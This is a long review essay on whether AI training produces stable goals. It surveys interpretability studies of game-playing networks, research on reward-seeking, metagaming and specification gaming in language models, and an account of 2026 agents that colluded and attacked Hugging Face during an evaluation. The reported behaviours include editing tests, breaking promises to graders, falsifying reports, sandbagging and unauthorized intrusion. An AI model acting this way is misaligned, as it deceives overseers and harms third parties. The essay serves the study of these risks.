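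Edits worked less well on ordinary hard levels. An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that edits redirected a box as intended in only 49% of cases. When the editing stopped, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it, as one would expect from a system that steers toward an outcome. The network also sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though every step carries a small penalty. These circles seem to give it time to compute, since its plans improve faster during them and making it wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

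Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that researchers can read the plan without a probe. Of the 96 grids of activations in the network's memory, 59 hold routes, and most of these stand for movement in a single direction. The researchers erased what some of the grids had carried over from the previous step:

| Grids disturbed | Drop in solve rate |
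|---|---|
| All 59 route grids | 57.6% |
| 37 random route grids | 41.3% |
| The 37 other grids | 10.5% |

The paper also explains much of how the network builds a plan. Connections between the grids extend each route by about one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Using this knowledge, the researchers multiplied the connections that extend routes by 1.4, which let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

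They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. On their account, the route grids also evaluate plans, though not quite as the training reward does. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the grids don't record a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

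This is strong evidence of a plan, and good evidence of something like search. In 2024 the team reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later work shows that routes do compete, but the process is closer to a race than a comparison of results. The parts are also less separate than in a car's route planner, because the same grids hold the plan and evaluate it. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 grids at all. Four other networks that started from different random numbers developed similar structures, which supports the convergence claim, but all of them had the same basic design.

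### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move without first trying moves out on a board. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate.

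A probe predicted where the player's second move (here, the rook's) would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. Patching that one square in a middle layer reduced the chance of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging square unrelated to either move had a smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult positions, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

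Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network looks ahead. When two lines of play were about equally good, disturbing a later move in one often made the network favour the other. Cruz also found traces in the network of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves. But the parts of the network that matter most differ between positions that lead to checkmate and those that don't, and Cruz can't rule out that the network is matching elaborate patterns instead of planning.

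Look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move, even when it works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have made after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appears in an earlier layer but isn't the final choice. The look-ahead works much as usual in these puzzles, but the last layers tend to substitute a safer move. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of those in which the network found and then dropped the correct move involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved.

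A second output of the network estimates who will win. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. In those cases, the network's look-ahead and its evaluation both favored the correct move, but it played a different one. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search that generates the network's training targets would have put 93% of the weight on the correct move.

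This counts against Arbital's prediction that people won't be able to name a specific, significant inconsistency in a strongly optimized system. Anyone who has read the paper can predict that the network will sometimes be too cautious when a sacrifice wins. A defender of the prediction can answer that the complete engine finds these moves if it searches for long enough. Caution also helps in other positions, since the edit that let the network solve 519 more of the general puzzles made it fail 129 that it had solved before. The network seems to combine look-ahead with rules of thumb that work well in ordinary games, and neither always determines its move.

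### Plans and goals in language models

Researchers know much less about how language models plan. Lindsey and colleagues published explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku's workings in 2025, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that these apply only to the prompts examined, whereas an analysis of a network's connections covers every input. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

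Parts of a language model can also conflict, as they do in the chess network. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies in which a model's middle layers contained the right answer but later layers overrode it, in one case because the prompt included false examples and in the other because the model tended to flatter the user. They also cite a 2025 finding by Nikankin and colleagues that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. A model that seems to follow one procedure may therefore be running many small ones.

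*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems improve, because appearing helpful may also serve other goals. The paper describes its work as a first step toward evaluating goal-directedness reliably.

### Measuring goal-directedness from outside

Other researchers try to measure goal-directedness from behaviour alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a goal that the investigator names. For each level of success at that goal, it finds the most random policy that reaches this level on average. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the system's actions than a guess that every action is equally likely.

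Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and each is equally likely. If the mouse reaches the cheese with probability p on either side, its score for the goal "reach the cheese", in bits per choice, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Three different mice would score as follows:

| Mouse | Cheese on either side | Cheese always on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
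| Goes to the cheese 9 times in 10 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 1 |

In the first test, the mouse that always goes right finds the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the goal of reaching cheese doesn't help predict it. In the second test, it scores the same as a mouse that really seeks cheese.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal it is given. To take invented numbers, suppose separate tests show that a model measures and adds well enough to find the tallest possible stack of blocks 90% of the time. If it finds the tallest stack only 60% of the time when asked to build one, it isn't making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI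 on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This is evidence against the idea that capable models apply all their abilities to their goal, though the models tested are more than a year old. The study also didn't test what the models would pursue without instructions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. It also objects that researchers who look for goals inside networks are probing for objectives that nobody has specified, and it concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The mouse examples partly support this conclusion, since the third mouse's score depends entirely on which test is used, but the test that moves the cheese is clearly the better one.

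### Structure over the course of training

If the convergence claim is right, internal structure should become cleaner as training continues. Bush and colleagues examined their Sokoban network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Its representation of plans improved together with its ability to benefit from waiting. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of this benefit appeared within 70 million steps. The benefit grew slightly until 200 million steps, then stayed flat on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned when to pause without being made to.

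These measurements track how good the plans are and how much extra time helps. Neither study measured whether the planning parts became more separate from the rest of the network. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2025 experiment on copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If the planning parts were becoming more separate, disturbing the route grids should do more damage in later copies than in earlier ones, while disturbing the other grids should do less.

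## Whether reinforcement learning on long tasks gives language models stable goals

Researchers have already compared copies of language models saved at different stages of training, though they tested the copies' behavior and not their internal workings. The results bear on an older dispute about models able to finish long tasks. Some theorists expected such models to come to pursue goals of their own, while others expected them to pursue whatever a user asked for and then stop.

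### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 language models were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or writing a series of novels with foreshadowing, and they also seemed to want very little. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), claimed in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that these were more or less the same fact. He uses "want" in a behavioural sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

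Long projects run into surprises, and there are too many possible ones to plan for. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game and has to recalculate after each reply. A system that finishes long projects must therefore keep finding new ways to reach the same target, because if it switched targets at each obstacle, it would rarely finish anything. Soares adds that the target needn't be the one developers trained for, just as humans act on the adaptations evolution gave them and don't try to maximize their fitness. An attempt to shut the system down would be another obstacle to reaching its target.

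The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this kind of wanting is too weak to support the usual worries about AI. A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around the obstacles to X, and with suitable tools it may well achieve X. The same model will do the same for Y if asked about Y instead. Its user can therefore change what it wants by changing the prompt, but arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things, because he thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that has consistently gone along with reward. He thought this tendency would grow with general competence and had little to do with the length of tasks.

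Another commenter described how a system might finish a six-month project without wanting the result. A person would review each hour of its work and rate how promising the actions looked. Training on those ratings would favour a model that tries to please the rater, and the rater would be the one who cared about the final outcome. A commenter whose views were closer to Soares's answered that a model which wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. The two agreed that heavy reinforcement learning would make that control less certain.

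One reader predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks without having general goals that hold across situations. The reader gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that win at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookshop, and an 85% chance that, if they could, a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", and that most of the disagreement was about this.

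Models can now do longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with the figure doubling about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

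Sixteen hours is two working days, still much less time than it takes to write a series of novels. But even much longer horizons wouldn't settle the dispute, because METR chooses the tasks. An agent that works around obstacles for 16 hours wants the result in Soares's sense, but it might have worked just as hard for the opposite result if METR had asked for it. To tell whether it has a goal of its own, researchers have to watch what it does when its instructions, its reward and its developers' wishes conflict.

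### Three motives with one score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed the *behavioural selection model* for reasoning about which motives training produces. It treats an AI system as containing many *cognitive patterns*, each of which sometimes controls what the system does. Training strengthens the patterns that were in control when the system received reward. The patterns that survive training will guide the system once people use it, so one can ask which patterns do most to cause their own survival.

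To answer this, Mallen and Shlegeris trace the consequences of an action. For a system that learns to write software, a simplified version of the chain is:

program passes the tests → grader gives a high reward → training strengthens the pattern → pattern has influence in deployment → pattern gains power in the long run

A pattern can aim at any point along this chain:

- A *fitness-seeker* aims at having influence in deployment, or at something just before it, such as reward.
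- A *schemer* aims at something further on, such as long-run power, and seeks reward because reward leads there.
- A *kludge* aims at several earlier things, such as matching the expected output or flattering the user, each of which has tended to bring reward in some kind of task.

The fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge can all get the highest possible score. Suppose that 2 in every 100 training tasks have a faulty test, which only a wrong program can pass. The fitness-seeker submits the wrong program because the grader will reward it. The schemer submits it because a low score might lead training to replace its goal before it has any power. The kludge submits it because one of its habits is to produce whatever the test expects. Each passes all 100 tests, while a system whose goal is to write correct programs passes 98. Reward therefore favours all three over the system with that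 goal, but it can't favour one of them over another, however long the training lasts.

This is a serious problem for the convergence claim. A fitness-seeker or a schemer would be crisp because it has a single goal that applies to every task, but a kludge wouldn't be. If all three score equally well, more pressure toward a high score doesn't select the crisp ones. The maze network that headed for both the cheese and the corner was a small example of the same problem.

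Something other than reward must then determine which kind of model training produces, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this the "implicit priors" of training. A goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a habit that fits only one, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also needs reasoning that it never uses in training, namely that it should stop seeking reward once doing so no longer serves its long-term goal. That reasoning may fade during training, leaving a fitness-seeker.

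Training on varied tasks should make a kludge of separate habits less likely, because each new kind of task would require another habit. Defenders of the convergence claim can fairly point out that developers now train on a very wide range of tasks. But a network may learn the habits first, and if they already earn nearly all the available reward, replacing them with one goal would gain little. Both arguments are conjectures about what is easy for networks to learn, and we can't settle which is right with a theorem about optimal behaviour.

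Fitness-seekers wouldn't all want the same thing either. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

One fitness-seeker might want the total reward on the current attempt, and another might want only the return on its present action, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can have either 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. The first agent waits for the 3 points. The second takes the 1 point now, because it values the later 3 points at only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an attempt. If that reward isn't discounted, the two agents always act alike, and nobody could tell from such training which one had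 emerged. A third kind of fitness-seeker would give up reward if doing so made developers more likely to deploy it.

The behavioural selection model also leaves out how a system might change its motives by thinking about them, or pick up new ones from its memory or from other copies of itself after release. Mallen and Shlegeris's three families are best read as possibilities that good scores can't rule out.

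### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A *grader* is the process that scores a model's outputs, and a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Fitness-seekers that aim at reward are reward-seeking, and so are schemers while they are being graded. A kludge needn't have any beliefs about a grader. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model whose goal is to help them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about the grader. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems.

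Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because models tend to treat such statements as tests. When a prompt told GPT-5.5 that users and the grader preferred different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote in the users' style. Højmark and colleagues instead gave models beliefs about what the grader rewards by fine-tuning them on invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented each belief as true, using about 4,600 documents per belief. The documents never show an AI acting on the belief, so a model can't learn the behaviour simply by imitation.

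In early trials, the researchers gave each model only one new belief. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore gave each model a pair of opposed beliefs instead, and gave a second copy of the model the same pair reversed.

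Let *f* be a feature of code, such as double quotation marks, G the grader, and D another authority, such as users. R is the share of programs that have the feature. Then

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users rather than the grader would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero, however often it used double quotation marks.

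Percentage-point gaps understate changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore make many of their comparisons in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln[R/(1 − R)]. On this scale, the gap between 30% and 80% is 2.2 and the gap between 90% and 99% is 2.4.

To validate the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role badly, and point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader. They can't rule out that the documents about the grader are more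 persuasive. Because every model read the same documents, changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to train them on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems, a form of *reward hacking*. For one of them, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points when the feature was a way of building lists in Python, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so this model had learned something broader than how to edit them. Most of its choices about a matter of style unrelated to its training could be predicted from what it believed the grader rewarded.

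The other reward hacker, a version of Kimi K2.5, had a gap of only 15 points, up from 2. Redwood Research had also had the impression that the gpt-oss version was the stronger reward-seeker during training, when it picked up the behavior faster and reasoned about it more openly. The difference is a problem for the convergence claim, because the same kind of training produced similar cheating in both models but made only one of them a clear reward-seeker. Kimi K2.5 may have needed more training, or responded less to documents about OpenAI. Either way, a developer who knows only that a model edits its tests can't tell whether it is a clear reward-seeker.

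### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues studied four copies of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The copies were saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned versions of each copy, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

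On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early copies to the late ones, whether the rival authority was users, the leadership or the fictional EU law. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, which suggests the copies weren't becoming more responsive to authority in general. Later copies' better absorption of documents might still explain the pattern, since it would enlarge an existing lean toward the grader but wouldn't tip an evenly balanced pair. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and found none that accounts for the rise.

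The rise was also uneven. It was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and sometimes doubtful on moral dilemmas and more realistic programming exercises. A model that consistently sought reward should have followed the grader in every setting. But the models were also worse at recalling the documents in complicated settings, so a small gap there could mean that the method failed. The same doubt would apply if the method found no gap in a new model.

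Choices of style harm nobody, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty as the feature. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Some documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, while others described the reverse. The models broke their promise this often:

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
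|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one example the researchers picked, the late copy recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make it fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The pattern held in a second test, where a model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

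The late copy broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read the documents, so documents that praised completion made little difference. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. Presumably it had assumed that graders reward finished tasks, which would have been a good guess during most of its training. The early copy broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets repeatedly mention honesty.

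The evidence here fits Christiano's expectation that successful systems would come to want reward. It fits less well with his point that a user can choose what a model wants by changing the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a copy of a model from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data mentioning a grader that rewards even numbers, and the copy answered 4.

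The late copy also pursued the grader's approval in harder variations of this test. When researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the copy decoded it and followed it. When they warned that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it still sometimes did so, in some cases because it had concluded that the warning was a bluff. This persistence fits Soares's description of wanting, even though the task was very short, requiring only a number as the answer.

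### Reasoning about the grader

Models often write such thoughts down. OpenAI, which studied this with Apollo Research, uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. Metagaming and reward-seeking can each occur without the other, because a model may think about the grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader's preferences without writing about them.

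Metagaming increased during the same stretch of o3's training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on any. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in tests of engineering ability. In the test about falsifying reports, it rose while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. Later copies of the model also searched their surroundings for a grader more often.

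Models that thought more about the grader didn't always behave differently. In one test, a model answers a private survey about which powers it would like to have, and then must give a safety board a copy of its answers. Later versions of the model considered a widening range of guesses about what the grader rewarded, but misbehaved about as often as earlier ones. Even a model with a definite aim, such as reward, could be hard to predict, because its behaviour would depend on its guesses about a grader it can't see. If those guesses varied between attempts, its errors would look erratic even though its aim never changed.

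All of these copies predate o3's safety training, and OpenAI compared the last of them with the released model. In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the released model learned to be honest for its own sake or learned not to write down its thoughts about graders.

Safety training achieved less in other tests. In a programming task that nobody could complete honestly, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores too well, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and bad behaviour (here, answering badly on purpose) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking might survive safety training because a model that misbehaves due to its beliefs about the grader can correct its score by changing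 those beliefs, without coming to care about anything new.

Such reasoning rarely appears in ordinary use. When OpenAI sampled recent conversations, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with its internal coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The reviewers could see only what the models wrote down, so the models could have considered a grader more often than this.

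Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of unwritten reasoning in newer models, from reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training attempts sampled, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, editing the activations to weaken the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is the same kind of evidence as the edits to the chess and Sokoban networks, and it shows that Claude Fable 5 uses what it knows about the grader. However, a model might use such knowledge to find out what its user wants.

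### Cheating before and after reasoning training

The o3 results come from one training run of one family of models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) cover more families in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, but with a less direct measure. They built eight settings that give a model an opportunity for *specification gaming*, which means scoring well through actions that its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the agent. If it withholds the link from 40% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 30%.

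One study compared four pairs of open-weight models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. A 32% increase would take a rate from 25% to 33%. The smallest increase came from the pair whose original model had already learned from the written reasoning of other trained models, so it may have picked up some of their habits.

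Some of the increase probably reflects greater skill. The untrained models had trouble making any progress in the harder settings, and a model has to be able to use the tools before it can cheat with them. This explanation doesn't apply to the multiple-choice questions, where gaming only requires choosing an answer that the prompt marks as likely to score well.

On average, gaming increased by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Much of the training had been on code and mathematics, so this looks like a kludge, whose habits would show up mainly in the kind of task that produced them. But a reward-seeker might also think about graders mostly in settings that resemble its training, and the 43% increase suggests that something carried over. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the models learned to cheat in training or only learned a style of reasoning that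 makes cheating more likely.

They also varied how long models reason before acting. More reasoning should make gaming more common if it is deliberate, but might make it less common if it is a habit, because the model has a chance to reconsider. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming, and two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it. So both explanations seem partly right, even within a single model.

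Instructions still had a large effect. Telling models not to use the particular trick lowered the gaming rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, and almost eliminated invalid sales. This partly restores the case for Christiano's view, which o3's answer of 4 had weakened. Most released models will at least sometimes follow a clear instruction even when breaking it would raise their score. But developers can forbid only the tricks they have thought of, and even specific instructions had less effect in the programming tasks.

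### Reward for its own sake or as a means

A grader gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. A model that wants reward for its own sake will do what it believes the grader rewards, and so will a schemer that wants to avoid modification until it has more power. They should behave differently once the grader can no longer constrain them. The schemer would then pursue its real goal, while the reward-seeking model would have reason to keep pursuing reward, and perhaps to seize control of whatever produces it.

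Redwood Research proposes what it calls an honest test. Developers would give a model real control over its own weights and training inside a sealed computer system and watch what it did. A model that wants reward on the current attempt should set its reward to the maximum. A schemer should hold back, because developers who saw it misbehave might not deploy it. The test only works if the model believes its control is real. A model like the late copy of o3, which could argue itself into treating a plain warning as a bluff, may never believe that.

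Readers of the o3 results disagreed about how to interpret the copy's answer of 4. One argued that only a model that wants immediate reward would follow a hint so openly, since a schemer would avoid exposing itself. One of the researchers replied that before safety training the copy had little reason to think exposure would harm it. A model with a long-term aim could also have developed a habit of seeking reward without thinking of that aim each time. The researcher doubted that o3 could have pursued such an aim coherently, but thought that nobody could tell from its behaviour which kind of reward-seeker it was. That seems right, and it makes the odd-number test poor evidence for either view.

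Redwood Research also warns against removing the motives that are easiest to see. If developers catch a model that grabs reward and train against this behavior, they may get a model that has a different goal, or one that has only learned to treat honest tests as deceptive. A model whose main goal is to be deployed would pass the test by behaving well, and would be harder to detect than the model it replaced.

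A model that pursues reward for its own sake would have a stable disposition but not a stable goal in the usual sense. It would always do what the grader rewards, but the outcome it worked toward would change with the grader. It might also pursue reward only within the current attempt.

Task length may matter here in a way that neither Soares nor Christiano emphasized. How far ahead such a model plans depends on what it treats as a single attempt. A plan that takes a month to produce results is useless to a model rewarded after an hour's work, but it might be useful to one that treats several months of deployment as a single attempt with a reward at the end. Training on longer tasks could therefore lead a model to plan further ahead without giving it a new goal. No study has yet shown this. Højmark and colleagues used mostly short, fairly simple programming tasks, and Nishimura-Gasparian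 and colleagues left out long tasks.

It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do when nobody is grading it, because there is then no reward to seek. It might act as though it were still in training, which Redwood Research considers quite plausible, or it might fall back on other motives, perhaps including a wish to help. Researchers can't easily test this, because a model that suspects it is being tested will also suspect that it is being graded. Some of the best evidence about agents that act outside their assigned environment therefore comes from accidents, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

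## What AI agents were pursuing in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack a real company. The incident is rare evidence of what capable agents pursue, because the agents' instructions, their expected score and their developers' wishes all conflicted, and the agents wrote down their reasoning for days.

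### The inquiry and its limits

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a removal.

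The researchers couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Sol made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR can't rule out that Sol was deliberately misleading, especially since copies of it had taken part in the attack. The inquiry didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

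### A check that didn't exist

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved by the permitted method. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. Within hours of making contact, the group knew how to work out the expected answer to any task without solving it. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI hadn't set one up and submitting the answers would have earned full marks. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

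This is close to an accidental version of the experiments that gave models false beliefs about their grader. The agents acted on what they believed the scorer rewarded, so their behaviour was reward-seeking in the broad sense. That doesn't show that they wanted a high score for its own sake. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used any other method, so an agent that only wanted to finish its task would also have worried about the check. But obedience can't explain the attack, because agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task.

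METR had an AI label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
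| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

There were 367 reasons in total, or nearly four per agent. The AI judged that the main reason was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and to find solutions or records for about 30. These two categories overlap, because records of other attempts might also have revealed how the scorer worked. The researchers didn't have time to check the AI's labels closely.

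Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One that later coordinated much of it hoped to find something new in other agents' records, and added that it had enough budget left to help others. Another, which had been directing hundreds of agents on other projects, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to those running its task. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. An agent should drop a plan that no longer serves its goal, but this one's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

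### Ending a run for the group

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Agents volunteered anyway, sometimes under pressure from others, and some crashed or ended their own runs while giving the group useful information. This looks like strong evidence that they cared about more than their own scores.

However, the organizers often recruited agents that had little budget left. Many volunteers also believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, because they had already seen an answer obtained in a forbidden way. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of passing its own task, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, adding three expected passes. An agent that cares about the total number of passes should go ahead whatever *p* is, while an agent that cares only about its own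 score should refuse if *p* is 50%. But if *p* is zero, the second agent has nothing to lose, so even a slight tendency to help or obey would make it volunteer.

The most informative cases are therefore those where an agent thought it could still pass. In one, an agent was preparing to run a type of experiment that it had been the first to propose, as a way to learn about the scorer. It was more than 90% confident in its existing answer and thought the experiment might pose a risk of over 20% to its own task. It cancelled the experiment, although other agents had already taken similar risks for the group.

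Another agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run. It reasoned that its "utility" might already be close to zero and agreed, though METR couldn't find out how the experiment went. A third agreed to a risky test and then tried to delay it for two hours. The third agent appears to have given in after another argued that it had nothing to lose and that hundreds would benefit. These agents weighed their own prospects against the group's, which is hard to explain if they cared only about the group.

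The rest of the evidence doesn't fit agents that cared only about their own scores either. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, though doing so couldn't improve its own result. Other agents shared discoveries that were useless for their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. The agents may have valued the group's success, or they may have had a habit of cooperating. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate this.

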